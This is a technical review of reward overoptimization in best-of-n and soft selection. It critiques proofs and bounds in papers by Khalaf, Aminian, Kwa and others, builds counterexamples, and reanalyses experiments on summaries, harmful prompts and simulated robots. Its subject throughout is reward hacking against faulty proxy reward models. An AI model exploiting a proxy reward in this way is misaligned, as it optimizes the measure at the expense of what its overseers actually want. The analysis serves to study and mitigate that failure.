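The mistake is in the third step. Karlin's theorem concerns one fixed function averaged under many distributions, but here the function, h_θ, changes with the distribution. For best-of-n, h_θ changes sign at u = e^(−1/n), which is 0.37 at n = 1, 0.92 at n = 12 and 0.99 at n = 100.

Suppose we fix the function at its form for n = 12 and average it under best-of-m for every m. Karlin's theorem applies to the resulting curve, so the curve changes sign at most once. But it equals the slope of expected true reward only at m = 12. At 13 candidates, the slope comes from a different function, which has its own curve. Because the slope takes only one point from each curve, the theorem's limit on each curve doesn't limit how often the slope changes sign.

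By Karlin's theorem, if the function goes from negative to positive and its average changes sign, the average must also go from negative to positive. Step 3 would therefore imply that the slope of expected true reward can only turn from negative to positive. That would allow reward grokking but rule out reward hacking, which the theorem was meant to explain. In the running example, the slope instead goes from positive to negative, from 0.159 at n = 1 to −0.002 at n = 100, which confirms that step 3 fails.

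### A counterexample

A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, but this one does not. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for those above the 99th, and 0 for all others. The reward model is roughly right over most of the range, overrates a group of bad answers near the top, and gives its very highest scores to answers that deserve them. Since the best of n answers falls below percentile u with probability uⁿ, expected true reward is

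V(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The table includes Best-of-Poisson at the same average number of draws.

| Average draws | Best-of-n | Best-of-Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both curves rise, fall and rise again, so each has two turning points. With three candidates, 60 percent of winners come from the good band between the 50th and 90th percentiles. With 25 candidates, 71 percent come from the bad band between the 90th and 99th, and with 300 candidates, 95 percent come from the top one percent. Replacing the sudden jumps in true reward with steep, smooth ramps changes the curves only slightly, so the jumps do not cause the turning points.

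The tilted distribution behaves the same way. Its expected true reward peaks at 0.58 near β = 4, drops to 0.30 near β = 26, and then rises towards 1. Soft best-of-n with a very large pool comes close to this curve, so its true reward can also turn twice. The theorem doesn't cover soft best-of-n, so this doesn't contradict it. In their appendix, Khalaf and colleagues describe the theorem as guaranteeing at least one hacking threshold for the other two methods, but it only shows that there is at most one turning point.

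Khalaf and colleagues repeated the theorem in their slides for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, where it covers any "greedy" method, meaning one that becomes more likely to choose high-scoring answers as its setting rises. They added no condition on the true reward and presented the search for a single maximum as the idea behind HedgeTune. No correction of the proof seems to have been published.

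### When a single peak does follow

The missing condition concerns the true reward. If Q itself rises and then falls as the percentile increases, expected true reward under best-of-n has at most one peak and no troughs. The proof is short if the slope is written with a function that doesn't change with n. Integrating by parts gives

V(n) = Q(1) − ∫₀¹ Q′(u)·uⁿ du

and differentiating with respect to n gives

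V′(n) = ∫₀¹ Q′(u)·(−ln u)·uⁿ du

The factor −ln u is never negative, so the integrand has the same sign as Q′. Let a be the percentile at which Q peaks, and divide both sides by aⁿ:

V′(n)/aⁿ = ∫₀¹ Q′(u)·(−ln u)·(u/a)ⁿ du

Below a, Q′ is positive and (u/a)ⁿ shrinks as n grows, so the positive part of the integral shrinks. Above a, Q′ is negative and (u/a)ⁿ grows, so the negative part grows in magnitude. The whole expression therefore falls as n rises and can cross zero at most once, from positive to negative. Dividing by the positive number aⁿ doesn't affect the sign, so V′(n) also changes sign at most once, from positive to negative.

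The argument also works for Best-of-Poisson, whose slope is

∫₀¹ Q′(u)·u(1−u)·e^(−μ(1−u)) du

Here u(1−u) replaces −ln u, and dividing by e^(−μ(1−a)) finishes the proof. The running example meets the condition because its true reward rises to the 92nd percentile and then falls. This explains why HedgeTune found the right peak there for both methods.

More generally, the expected true reward under best-of-n, V(n), cannot switch between rising and falling more often than Q does, because uⁿ also satisfies the stronger total positivity conditions that Karlin's theorem requires for multiple sign changes. In the counterexample, Q rises, falls and rises again, and V(n) also switches direction twice, the most this limit allows.

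The condition is plausible for a reward model that ranks answers well up to some level and whose only fault is overrating bad ones beyond it. It is less plausible for an average over many prompts, even if it holds for each prompt. Suppose that on half the prompts only answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, while on the other half only the top one percent are. The curve of expected true reward has at most one peak for each half. The average of the two curves is the counterexample's curve at half the height. It rises from 0.21 with one candidate to 0.32 with three, falls to 0.15 with 25, and rises again to 0.48 with 300. HedgeTune has to choose its single setting from this average curve.

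### The test by end-point slopes

Khalaf and colleagues' test for the four shapes also gives the wrong answer for their own running example, where Q(u) = u¹²·(1−u)/C. Expected true reward in that example more than triples, from 0.187 to 0.679, before it falls. But the slope of Q is zero at u = 0 and about −34 at u = 1, which the table of shapes lists as immediate decline.

The lemma behind the test treats zero slopes differently from the table. It implies a turning point whenever exactly one end slope is zero. This would give the right answer for the running example but the wrong one when true reward is u², a case the table handles correctly. There, the slopes are 0 and 2, and expected true reward is n/(n+2), which always rises with n.

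The test can also fail when neither end slope is zero. Suppose true reward rises linearly from 0 to 1 at the 20th percentile, then falls linearly back to 0 at the top. The end slopes are 5 and −1.25, so the test predicts reward hacking. But expected true reward falls from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.40 with two and 0.31 with three, which is immediate decline.

The lemma's proof assumes that at the weakest setting nearly all selected answers have percentiles close to 0, so that only the slope of Q there matters. But the weakest setting of best-of-n is n = 1, where the selected percentile is uniformly distributed and 90 percent of answers lie above 0.1. The initial direction depends on the whole curve. The gain from a second candidate is

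V(2) − V(1) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·(2u − 1) du = 2·Cov(Q(u), u)

with u uniform between 0 and 1. A second candidate therefore helps exactly when proxy percentile and true reward are positively correlated across the reference model's answers, which is easy to check with labelled data.

The slope at the other end, u = 1, is more informative, because with enough candidates nearly all winners come from the very top. If Q slopes down there, expected true reward must eventually fall as the number of candidates grows, though this may happen only at a number nobody would use.

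### What to do instead of trusting a root

In the counterexample, the slope of V(n) is zero at both n = 3.4 and n = 24.7, so which one a root-finder returns depends on where it starts.

| Starting interval for bisection | Slopes at the two ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | positive, negative | n = 3.4, the lower peak |
| 10 to 300 | negative, positive | n = 24.7, the trough |
| 1 to 1,000 | positive, positive | no sign change, so no root |

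Bisection can return a trough in true reward instead of a peak, and the trough is the worst choice of n. Newton's method, which Khalaf and colleagues suggest as an alternative, can also converge to either root. Checking that the slope goes from positive to negative at the root rules out a trough, but it doesn't show whether there is a higher peak elsewhere.

Noise in the labels can add roots. HedgeTune uses the true score of each labelled answer, so if answers are scored only as right or wrong, the estimated Q jumps between 0 and 1 many times even if the real curve has one smooth peak. Averaging over many answers removes most of these jumps at small n. At large n, a single mislabelled answer near the top can create a false turning point.

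Grid search avoids these problems if it covers the whole range, including n = 1 in case it is best not to select at all. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, raising n by 10 percent changes expected true reward by at most 0.035, because that is the largest value of x − x^1.1 for x between 0 and 1. Testing every whole number up to 20, then increasing n in steps of at most 10 percent, takes about 65 values to reach n = 1,000. Expected true reward at a peak between two tested values is then at most 0.035 higher than at either of them.

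With labelled pools of only 50 answers, however, a developer facing the counterexample would choose n = 3 and never learn that 300 candidates do much better. In some of Khalaf and colleagues' AlpacaFarm runs, true reward also rises again at larger n, so a fall at moderate n doesn't prove that it will keep falling.

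## When smoothing helps against a faulty reward model

Labelled answers can show which setting works best for one language model and one reward model, but not why softer selection helps with some reward models and hurts with others. Aminian and colleagues study this question using regret, the expected true reward of the best possible answers minus that of the answers a selection rule returns. They convert both the true reward and the reward model's score to percentiles, so a best possible answer has a true reward of 1, and regret is 1 minus the expected true reward of the returned answers.

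### Coverage and tilted error

The bounds depend on n, β, how wrong the reward model is, and coverage, which describes how often the reference model writes top answers. C_true is 1 divided by the reference model's probability of writing an answer with the highest true reward, and C_proxy is the same for the highest proxy reward. If the reference model writes a best answer 5 percent of the time, C_true is 20. A larger value means that top answers are rarer.

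The second quantity is the tilted error,

ε_β = (1/β)·ln E[exp(β·(true reward − proxy reward)²)]

where the average is over the reference model's answers. Near β = 0 this is the ordinary mean squared error. As β grows, the exponential gives the largest errors more weight, and in the limit only the single worst error counts. If a reward model is wrong by 1 on 5 percent of answers and exactly right on the rest, ε_β is 0.05 at β = 0, 0.13 at β = 1.9, 0.70 at β = 10, and 1 in the limit.

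The first version of the paper, which Aminian and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, used raw rewards. With percentiles instead, a reward model that ranks all the answers correctly has zero error, no matter how distorted its scale is.

### Bounds on KL divergence

The bound by Aminian and colleagues that Phan and colleagues later tested limits the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference model to

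ln( n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−β)) )

Percentiles lie between 0 and 1, so each competing candidate's weight is at least e^(−β) times the selected candidate's. Soft best-of-n can therefore make an answer at most n/(1 + (n−1)·e^(−β)) times as likely as under the reference model, so the divergence is at most the logarithm of that factor. This bound is zero at β = 0 and approaches ln n as β grows. For hard selection, it is looser than the bound ln n − (n−1)/n that Beirami and colleagues proved.

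A second bound compares soft selection by true reward with soft selection by proxy reward. The divergence between their outputs is at most

n·β·√ε_β / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−β)) × (1 + n·e^(2β)/(n−1)²)

For large n this is about β·e^β·√ε_β, so the possible damage from a given error grows exponentially with β. Aminian and colleagues see a trade-off between the two bounds. A larger β leaves more room for improvement over the reference model, but a smaller one keeps the output closer to what the true reward would have selected.

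### The regret bound

Their main theorem states that the regret of soft best-of-n is at most

√ε_β·(√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2·ln(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + ln(C_true)/β

The first of the three terms is the loss from tilting by the proxy reward instead of the true one, and it rises with β because ε_β does. The second is the loss from having only n candidates, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The third is the loss from softness, which arises because a tilted distribution sometimes returns an answer that isn't the best, even with a perfect reward model. It shrinks as β grows. For hard best-of-n, the third term disappears and ε_β becomes the squared worst error, ε_∞.

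Aminian and colleagues evaluate the bound in a simple case with 256 candidates and rewards of 0 or 1. The reference model writes a good answer 5 percent of the time, and the reward model approves 5 percent of answers and is wrong about 5 percent. The bound for soft best-of-n is lowest at β = 1.9. They don't report the actual regret, but it is easy to calculate because these percentages imply that exactly half of the approved answers are good.

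| | Soft, β = 1.9 | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Error term | 3.25 | 8.94 |
| Limited candidates | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Softness | 1.58 | 0 |
| Upper bound on regret | 5.20 | 9.32 |
| Actual regret | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Neither bound gives any information here, because regret can never exceed 1 and the error term alone is at least 2.0 at every β. The bounds also rank the two rules in the wrong order, since any softening makes the result worse in this case. Hard selection almost always returns an approved answer, and approved answers are good half the time. Soft selection at β = 1.9 returns an approved answer only about 26 percent of the time, and the other answers it returns are good less than 3 percent of the time.

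The paper also evaluates disagreement rates of 15 and 50 percent with the same coverage. Those rates are impossible, because two groups that each contain 5 percent of answers can differ on at most 10 percent of answers.

Using tighter intermediate quantities from the proof lowers the soft bound to about 2.5, which is still uninformative. The problem is worse with free-form text, because almost no answers share a percentile. If the best answer is unique and has a one-in-a-million probability, C_true is a million, and the error term is at least 1,000 times √ε_β.

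### A lower bound is not lower regret

Aminian and colleagues use these formulas to say when smoothing is preferable. With very many candidates, the soft bound is the lower of the two if

β·(√ε_∞ − √ε_β) ≥ ln(C_true) / (√C_proxy + √C_true)

The left side is large when the worst error is much larger than the typical one. It isn't generally zero at β = ∞, although the paper argues that it is zero both there and at β = 0, and so must peak somewhere in between. In the example, it approaches 1.5 as β grows. Since the right side is 0.33, the soft bound is lower at every β above about 0.45. With 256 candidates, it is still lower at β = 1,000 (9.31 versus 9.32), where the two rules are practically identical.

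A lower upper bound on regret is a better guarantee, but the actual regret can be anywhere below it, so comparing two upper bounds can't show which rule has less regret. The bound for hard best-of-n also falls steadily as n grows, so it can't describe the decline in true reward that smoothing is supposed to prevent.

The paper also gives lower bounds on regret. With 32 candidates and the same coverage, the lower bound for hard selection is 0.19 if the reward model is perfect, which is the chance that no candidate is good. If the reward model makes any error in this 0-or-1 setting, the bound drops to −0.81, which is uninformative because regret is never negative. A higher lower bound guarantees more regret, although the paper's plot labels higher values as better.

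As expected, hard selection has the better upper bound when the reward model is accurate. In Aminian and colleagues' experiment, smoothing helped when the reward model was weak. Huang and colleagues (2025) respond to the same kind of reward model error with a pessimistic selection rule that replaces the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

The tilted error measures how large the errors are, but not where they fall in the ranking. Smoothing depends mainly on where they fall.

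Khalaf and colleagues tested the most favourable pattern in their single-prompt experiment, using a true reward they constructed. The true reward equalled the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where it fell linearly as the proxy rose. When this fault affected only the top 5 percent of answers, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n once there were about 50 or more candidates.

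A more severe version can be solved by hand. Suppose true reward equals the percentile up to 0.95, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the top. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

V(n) = 19·(1 − 0.95ⁿ)/(n + 1)

The true reward under hard selection peaks at 0.72 with six candidates and drops to 0.34 with 50. Soft best-of-50 reaches about 0.71 at β = 7.5, and about 30 percent of its answers come from the faulty region, compared with 92 percent under hard selection. Smoothing therefore roughly doubles the true reward with 50 candidates, but hard selection from only six works just as well.

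### Errors spread over the whole ranking

Now suppose that the proxy percentile is exactly right for half of all answers and random for the other half. The average true reward at percentile u is then 0.25 + 0.5u, which keeps rising up to the highest percentile. Best-of-100 reaches an average true reward of 0.75, while soft best-of-100 at β = 5 reaches only 0.65. This reward model's mean squared error is 0.083, five times that of the previous one (0.017), yet smoothing only lowers the true reward, because high-scoring answers are still better on average than the rest, even though they are worse than their scores suggest.

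If true reward instead falls throughout as the proxy rises, the best setting is β = 0. The within-pool covariance between the two determines how average true reward changes with β, and it is never positive in this case. When true reward is 1 − u, it averages 0.50 for an unselected answer, 0.19 for a tilted distribution at β = 5, and 0.01 for best-of-100. Khalaf and colleagues also note that the reference model is optimal when the proxy always conflicts with the true reward.

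This argument only works if the true reward falls as the proxy score rises, over the whole range of scores. A negative correlation isn't enough, because the best answers may still have the highest proxy scores, as in the earlier example of reward grokking. If the proxy is unrelated to the true reward, every β gives the same expected true reward, and selection only moves the output away from the reference model.

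### Heavy-tailed errors in raw scores

Converting raw scores to percentiles removes information about how extreme they are. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty gives no protection when the proxy reward has such a tail under the reference model. For any target score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

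The construction leaves the model almost unchanged but makes extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1, and a policy raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Scores above 1,000 average 1,500, so this adds about 1.5 to the average score, with a divergence from the original model of only 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000,000 to one in a million also adds about 1.5, with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e^(−t), raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to one in a thousand produces a divergence of about 1 nat, so the divergence does not vanish as t grows.

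True reward barely changes in the heavy-tailed case, because at least 99.9 percent of the output stays the same. If the true reward has a light tail, its average tends towards a value no higher than the reference model's, even as the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They prove only that such policies exist, and they note that training might find other policies, including ones with higher true reward.

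If the scores have a heavy tail, the average of exp(β × score) is infinite for every β above zero, so soft selection's tilted distribution on raw scores doesn't exist. Soft best-of-n still runs, because the weights in any pool of candidates are finite, but its output doesn't approach a fixed distribution as n grows.

For example, suppose a pool has 99 candidates with a raw score of 1 and one bad answer with a score of 15 because of a large error. The table gives the bad answer's chance of being selected at β = 1. For the percentile row, assume the other 99 scores differ slightly from one another.

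| Scale | Chance of selecting the outlier |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 99.99% |
| Standardized scores | 99.6% |
| Percentiles | 1.6% |

With raw scores, soft selection is practically the same as hard selection here. Standardizing barely helps, because 99 similar scores keep the standard deviation small. With percentiles, the outlier has only a small advantage, whether its score is 15 or 15 million. Even at β = 5, soft selection would pick it only 4.9 percent of the time. The bad answer still ranks first, but using percentiles limits how much one error can matter. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward function prevents the catastrophic case.

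Light tails lead to the opposite result if the error is independent of the true reward. The weight exp(β × (quality + error)) is the product of exp(β × quality) and exp(β × error), so tilting raises quality exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β. The error only adds to the KL divergence, so hedging against it only lowers quality. With quality and error both standard normal, the average quality is β and the divergence is β² nats, twice what a perfect reward model would need. More generally, Kwa and colleagues proved that when quality has no upper limit and both parts have light tails, expected quality grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero.

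They obtained a similar split for a different selection method, which keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, expected quality returns to the reference average if the errors are independent and have a much heavier tail than quality, but grows without limit if the errors have sufficiently light tails. The first result matches the decline under best-of-n that Gui, Shao and colleagues derived for Student's t errors.

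Kwa and colleagues examined how heavy the tails are in two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from Llama-7B-chat looked roughly normal. The smaller model's scores on random tokens also looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. Using the best one for 1 percent of outputs would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

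This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these two models. But a light-tailed score doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, and according to the paper, the error probably depends on quality in practice. This matters because, in the running example, selecting too sharply lowers true reward even though the proxy reward is bounded.

### What softmax selection cannot reach

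In the running example, true reward reaches its maximum of 1 at percentile 12/13, or about 0.92. One could target that point directly by returning the candidate at the corresponding rank instead of the top one.

| Candidates n | Rank returned, from the top | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1st | 0.679 |
| 25 | 2nd | 0.805 |
| 100 | 8th | 0.941 |
| 1,000 | 77th | 0.994 |

With 12 candidates, picking the one at a fixed relative rank is the same as ordinary best-of-n at the n where its true reward peaks. As the pool grows, the candidate at that rank gets closer to the desired percentile, and its true reward approaches 1.0. Soft best-of-100 reaches a true reward of only 0.672 at its best β.

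Softmax selection falls short because a higher score always gets a higher weight, so no β can make an answer at the 92nd percentile more likely to be chosen than one at the 99th. Lowering β reduces the share of overrated answers from the top, but it also increases the share of poor answers from lower down.

In best-of-n, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, the output density never falls as the percentile rises. Any density with this property is a mixture of uniform distributions, each covering some top fraction of the range, so it can't do better than the best of those distributions. In the running example, the best is a random choice among the top 13.5 percent of answers, which gives 0.804. Changing the shape of the weights could therefore improve on softmax, but exceeding 0.804 requires giving some higher-scoring answers less probability than lower-scoring ones.

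Returning a fixed rank needs the same labels as HedgeTune and depends heavily on locating the peak correctly. If the rule picks the 98th percentile instead of the 92nd, its true reward in a large pool falls to 0.53. If a better reward model later makes true reward equal to the percentile, the old rule still returns answers with a true reward of about 0.92, while best-of-100 would reach 0.99. The rule also works this well only because every answer at the 92nd percentile has a true reward of 1 in this example. Real answers at the same percentile vary in quality, so the rule can only reach the highest average true reward found at any one percentile.

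## Measured gains in language models and robot control

Researchers have tested soft selection on summaries, instruction following, harmful prompts and simulated robots. It beat hard best-of-n in each case under at least some conditions. How much of the gain is due to soft selection depends on how many candidates hard best-of-n chose from.

### Which best-of-n to compare with

A soft rule that draws n candidates has two natural baselines. One is best-of-n with the same n, which keeps the computation equal. The other is best-of-n with the number of candidates that gives the highest true reward. If n is past the hacking threshold, the first baseline's true reward is already falling, and almost any weakening of the selection will beat it, including drawing fewer candidates. Only comparison with the second baseline shows whether softness itself helps.

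A developer can always avoid the first baseline, because a program that has already drawn 100 candidates can return the best of the first 12. Its output then has exactly the same distribution as best-of-12.

The second comparison also needs care because hard selection is soft selection with β = ∞. On the answers used for the search, searching over both n and β therefore cannot do worse than searching over n alone. A fair test tunes both rules on one set of prompts and compares them on another. Gui, Shao and colleagues ran a test close to this one and found that lowering n and softening the selection gave nearly equal gains on held-out prompts.

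In theory, softness can improve on the best fixed n. When β is large, the runner-up wins only if its score nearly ties with the top score. Expanding the expected true reward for large β, with percentiles as rewards and n above 2, gives a change relative to hard selection of about

(π²/12)·n(n−1)·[V(n−2) − Q(1)]/β²

where V(n−2) is the expected true reward of best-of-(n−2) and Q(1) is the average true reward at the very top of the ranking. A little softness therefore helps exactly when the reward model's favourite answers are worse than the average winner among n−2 candidates. In the running example Q(1) is zero, so it helps even at the best fixed n. With 12 candidates and β = 100, the expected true reward is about 0.683, compared with 0.679 for hard selection. The difference is far too small for any of the experiments below to detect.

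### A reward model reversed at the top

Khalaf and colleagues ran their controlled test on a single Reddit post asking for dating advice. A small Pythia language model wrote 60,000 summaries of the post, and a reward model for summaries scored them. The researchers treated these scores as the true reward and built a faulty proxy from them. The proxy equals the true reward for most summaries, but in the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent it falls linearly as the true reward rises, so the best summaries in that group get the group's lowest proxy scores. Using one prompt kept the scores comparable, but the test doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts.

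For each setting, the researchers selected a summary 300 times, compared it each time with a randomly chosen one, and counted a success if its true reward was at least 10 percent higher. They reported the success rate, which they call a calibrated reward, instead of the average true reward. If true rewards are percentiles, a summary at percentile t beats a random one by at least 10 percent with probability t/1.1, so the success rate is the average percentile divided by 1.1. It is 45 percent with no selection and cannot exceed 91 percent.

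On this measure, tuned soft selection gained about 10 percent over hard selection with the same n when only the top 5 percent was wrong and n, the number of candidates, was about 50 or more. Hard best-of-n peaked at a smaller n, which HedgeTune located, but the 10 percent is not a gain over that peak.

The printed formula is hard to reconcile with a gain this large. It reorders only the top 5 percent of summaries, so even with very many candidates, hard selection returns one at about the 95th percentile of true reward. On a percentile scale, no rule could improve on that by more than about 5 percent. The experiment may have used raw scores, which can vary widely at the top, or a harsher reversal than the formula describes.

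Random error could also account for part of the gain. With 300 trials and a success rate of 80 percent, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. The experiment covered 150 values of β. If all of them were equally good, the one with the highest measured success rate would appear about 6 points better than it is. The actual overestimate should be smaller, because many of the values are clearly worse than the best and are unlikely to be picked.

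### Small reward models with noisy labels

The second experiment is closer to ordinary practice because the proxy's faults come from training rather than a formula. It used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with simulated human preferences. The reference model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, and the data contained 12,600 of its answers to each prompt. AlpacaFarm's reward model, trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward.

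Khalaf and colleagues then trained much smaller proxy models, with 44 million parameters, to predict which of two answers the true reward prefers. They used 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, either with correct labels or with 25 percent of the labels flipped at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. They trained each combination with four random seeds, for 32 proxy models in all. A label that is right 75 percent of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information, so 80,000 noisy labels carry about as much as 15,000 correct ones.

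The curves of true reward against the number of candidates fall into several types. In many runs, the true reward under best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson rose to a peak and then declined. This happened even with correct labels, but was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer training pairs. In those runs, the true reward under soft selection with a well-chosen β reached the same maximum as under the other two methods, then stayed nearly flat as the number of candidates grew.

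Both comparisons are possible here. At a large fixed n, soft selection is clearly better because the performance of best-of-n has declined from its peak. When best-of-n uses its best n, the two methods perform about equally well.

The flat curve is expected, because at a fixed β the output approaches the tilted distribution as the pool grows. A developer who sets β well therefore does not need to tune n carefully. Hard selection has no β, so a developer who uses it only has to tune n.

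In some runs the true reward fell from the start, so it was best to take a single answer without any selection. This is strange, because expected true reward falls between one candidate and two only if the answer the proxy prefers in a random pair is, on average, the worse one. The proxies were trained to pick the better answer in such pairs, from labels that were right at least 75 percent of the time. Even a proxy that had learned nothing would leave the true reward unchanged on average. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with a large training set the proxy's errors may show up early, while with a small one a few candidates can give a deceptive gain. That doesn't explain why a proxy would do worse than chance. Overfitting during the five passes through the data might make a proxy useless on new answers, but it wouldn't normally make it reliably wrong.

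In a few runs with noisy labels, using 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, true reward fell or stayed level over small and medium numbers of candidates, then rose suddenly. Khalaf and colleagues leave this late rise for future work. It matters for the choice of rule because soft selection at a moderate β stays flat and would miss the rise, as would a small fixed n.

### Checkable answers and an outside judge

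The first version of the paper, from June 2025, contained only these experiments and the worked example. The abstract of the NeurIPS version adds mathematics and reasoning tests, where a program can check whether the selected answer is right. In their slides, Khalaf and colleagues name two of these benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They report that hedging reduced reward hacking on both, even with an eight-billion-parameter reward model. This answers the objection that the 44-million-parameter proxy in the AlpacaFarm experiments is far weaker than the reward models developers normally use.

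The slides give no numerical gain for these tests. They claim a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model, which is not the same as higher accuracy than the best fixed n. Whether the trade-off is better depends on the shape of the true reward. In the running example it is no better at the peaks, because the tilted distribution at its best β has a lower true reward than best-of-12 and is slightly further from the reference model.

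Aminian and colleagues tested soft selection on safety. OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, wrote several answers to each prompt from Attaq, a set of prompts meant to draw harmful answers. They tried several values of β using two reward models, a strong one (ArmoRM 8B) and a weak one (Beaver 7B). GPT-4o then scored the selected answer as harmful (0), somewhat harmful (1) or safe (2), and this score served as the true reward.

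With the weak reward model, the judge's score fell at large n under hard selection, and smoothing reduced the fall. Aminian and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not report the size of the gain or a significance test. They conclude that some β beats hard selection for a given number of candidates, so they too compare the methods at the same n. They do not compare soft selection with hard selection at its own best n, though the fall at large n implies that using fewer candidates would also have helped.

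The judging instructions define the scores as 0, 1 and 2, but the last line lists them as "1, 2, or 3". A judge that followed the last line could not give the lowest score, and a 3 would have no defined meaning. This mistake may have added noise.

It is also unclear what "weak" means in this experiment. The project behind Beaver trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. If Aminian and colleagues used the helpfulness model, it may have ranked answers accurately for helpfulness while still favouring detailed replies to dangerous requests. The judge scored only harm, so a refusal or an irrelevant answer could get full marks. The decline at large n would then come from selecting for the wrong goal rather than from errors in estimating the right one. Softer selection limits the damage in either case, but a better remedy for the wrong goal is a reward model that also scores harm.

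### Robot control with a faulty simulator

The largest test with published numbers is in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*. Khattar and colleagues used π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on LIBERO-Safety. In this simulated benchmark, a robot arm must complete household tasks without bad grasps or contact with obstacles and human hands. The researchers ran 60 task cases ten times each, for 600 episodes per setting. An episode counts as a safe completion if the robot reaches the full goal and violates no constraint.

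At each decision, the model proposes up to 75 short sequences of actions. A simulator predicts the next five control steps for each one, and a scoring rule weights safety and progress equally. The robot carries out the selected sequence, and the process repeats. Khattar and colleagues introduced three faults, only into the simulator used for scoring. The first adds random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to each predicted object coordinate. The second makes the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third makes it respond too strongly.

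To see how selection goes wrong, the researchers counted unsafe actions that the simulator had predicted to be safe. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the count rose from 17 to 50 with the under-responsive arm and from 16 to 42 with the over-responsive one. No filter based on the same simulator can remove these actions, because the simulator predicts that they are safe. With position noise, the researchers applied a rule that picks only among candidates predicted to be safe, and the count rose from 95 to 161. That comparison is less reliable because they left out 268 decisions with 5 candidates, where no candidate was predicted to be safe, and none with 75. The omitted decisions were probably among the most dangerous, so including them only with 75 candidates may account for some of the rise.

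The soft rule was soft best-of-75, with β set to 0.5, 2, 8 or 16. The next table shows the best β for each fault.

| Simulator fault | Safe completion, hard | Safe completion, soft | Violations, hard | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-responsive arm (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive arm (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Position noise (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

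With no selection at all, the robot completed 43.8 percent of episodes safely and violated a constraint in 10.3 percent.

The gains in safe completion are 26, 26 and 8 episodes out of 600. If the episodes are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 2.9 points, so the two larger gains are about 1.5 standard errors each. Comparing the rules case by case would be more precise, because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. However, Khattar and colleagues compared the β values on the same episodes that they report. If all four values were equally good, the best of them would still score about 2 points above their common average by chance, nearly half of each larger gain.

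No single β was best on both measures for every fault, but β = 16 gave more safe completions than hard selection with all three faults. The soft rule had 318 against 292 with the under-responsive arm, 273 against 267 with position noise, and at least 298 against 287 with the over-responsive arm. The 298 is a minimum because it covers only the 57 cases for which Khattar and colleagues give a count. In total, the soft rule had at least 43 more safe completions in 1,800 episodes, a gain of 2.4 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7, so chance could still explain the difference.

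These values of β are not comparable with those for percentiles, because Khattar and colleagues divide each score by a typical spread of scores within a decision, which they estimate once for each fault. At β = 16, a candidate whose score is one typical spread higher than another's is nearly nine million times as likely to be chosen. Selection at that setting almost always picks the top-scoring candidate at most decisions where the candidates clearly differ, and is random mainly where the simulator gives them similar scores. On the raw score scale, the best values of β for the three faults are about 650, 350 and 18.

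With position noise, no selection rule could gain much. The selected actions had an average predicted score of 0.190, but only 0.020 when an accurate simulator rescored them. Errors of 10 centimetres are as large as the movements the scoring rule rewards, so the ranking was close to random.

Another comparison casts doubt on the idea that soft selection helps by correcting for simulator errors. With a perfect simulator and hard selection from 75 candidates, the robot completed 49.8 percent of episodes safely. With a faulty arm model and soft selection, the rates were 53.0 and 52.2 percent. The differences are around one standard error, so they may be chance. If they are real, soft selection must be correcting something other than simulator errors. The scoring rule looks only five steps ahead, so even with a perfect simulator it is a proxy for finishing the task, and some randomness may help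 the robot leave a position where the top-scoring action makes no progress. Testing soft selection with the perfect simulator would separate the two explanations, but Khattar and colleagues report it only with the faulty ones.

All of these figures compare the soft rule with hard selection from the same 75 candidates. The clearest comparison with the best fixed number of candidates comes from the hardest level of the human-safety tasks with the over-responsive arm. Hard selection completed 82 percent of those 50 episodes safely with 30 candidates and 70 percent with 75. Soft selection from 75 candidates at β = 16 completed 68 percent safely, so drawing fewer candidates worked better than softening in this group.

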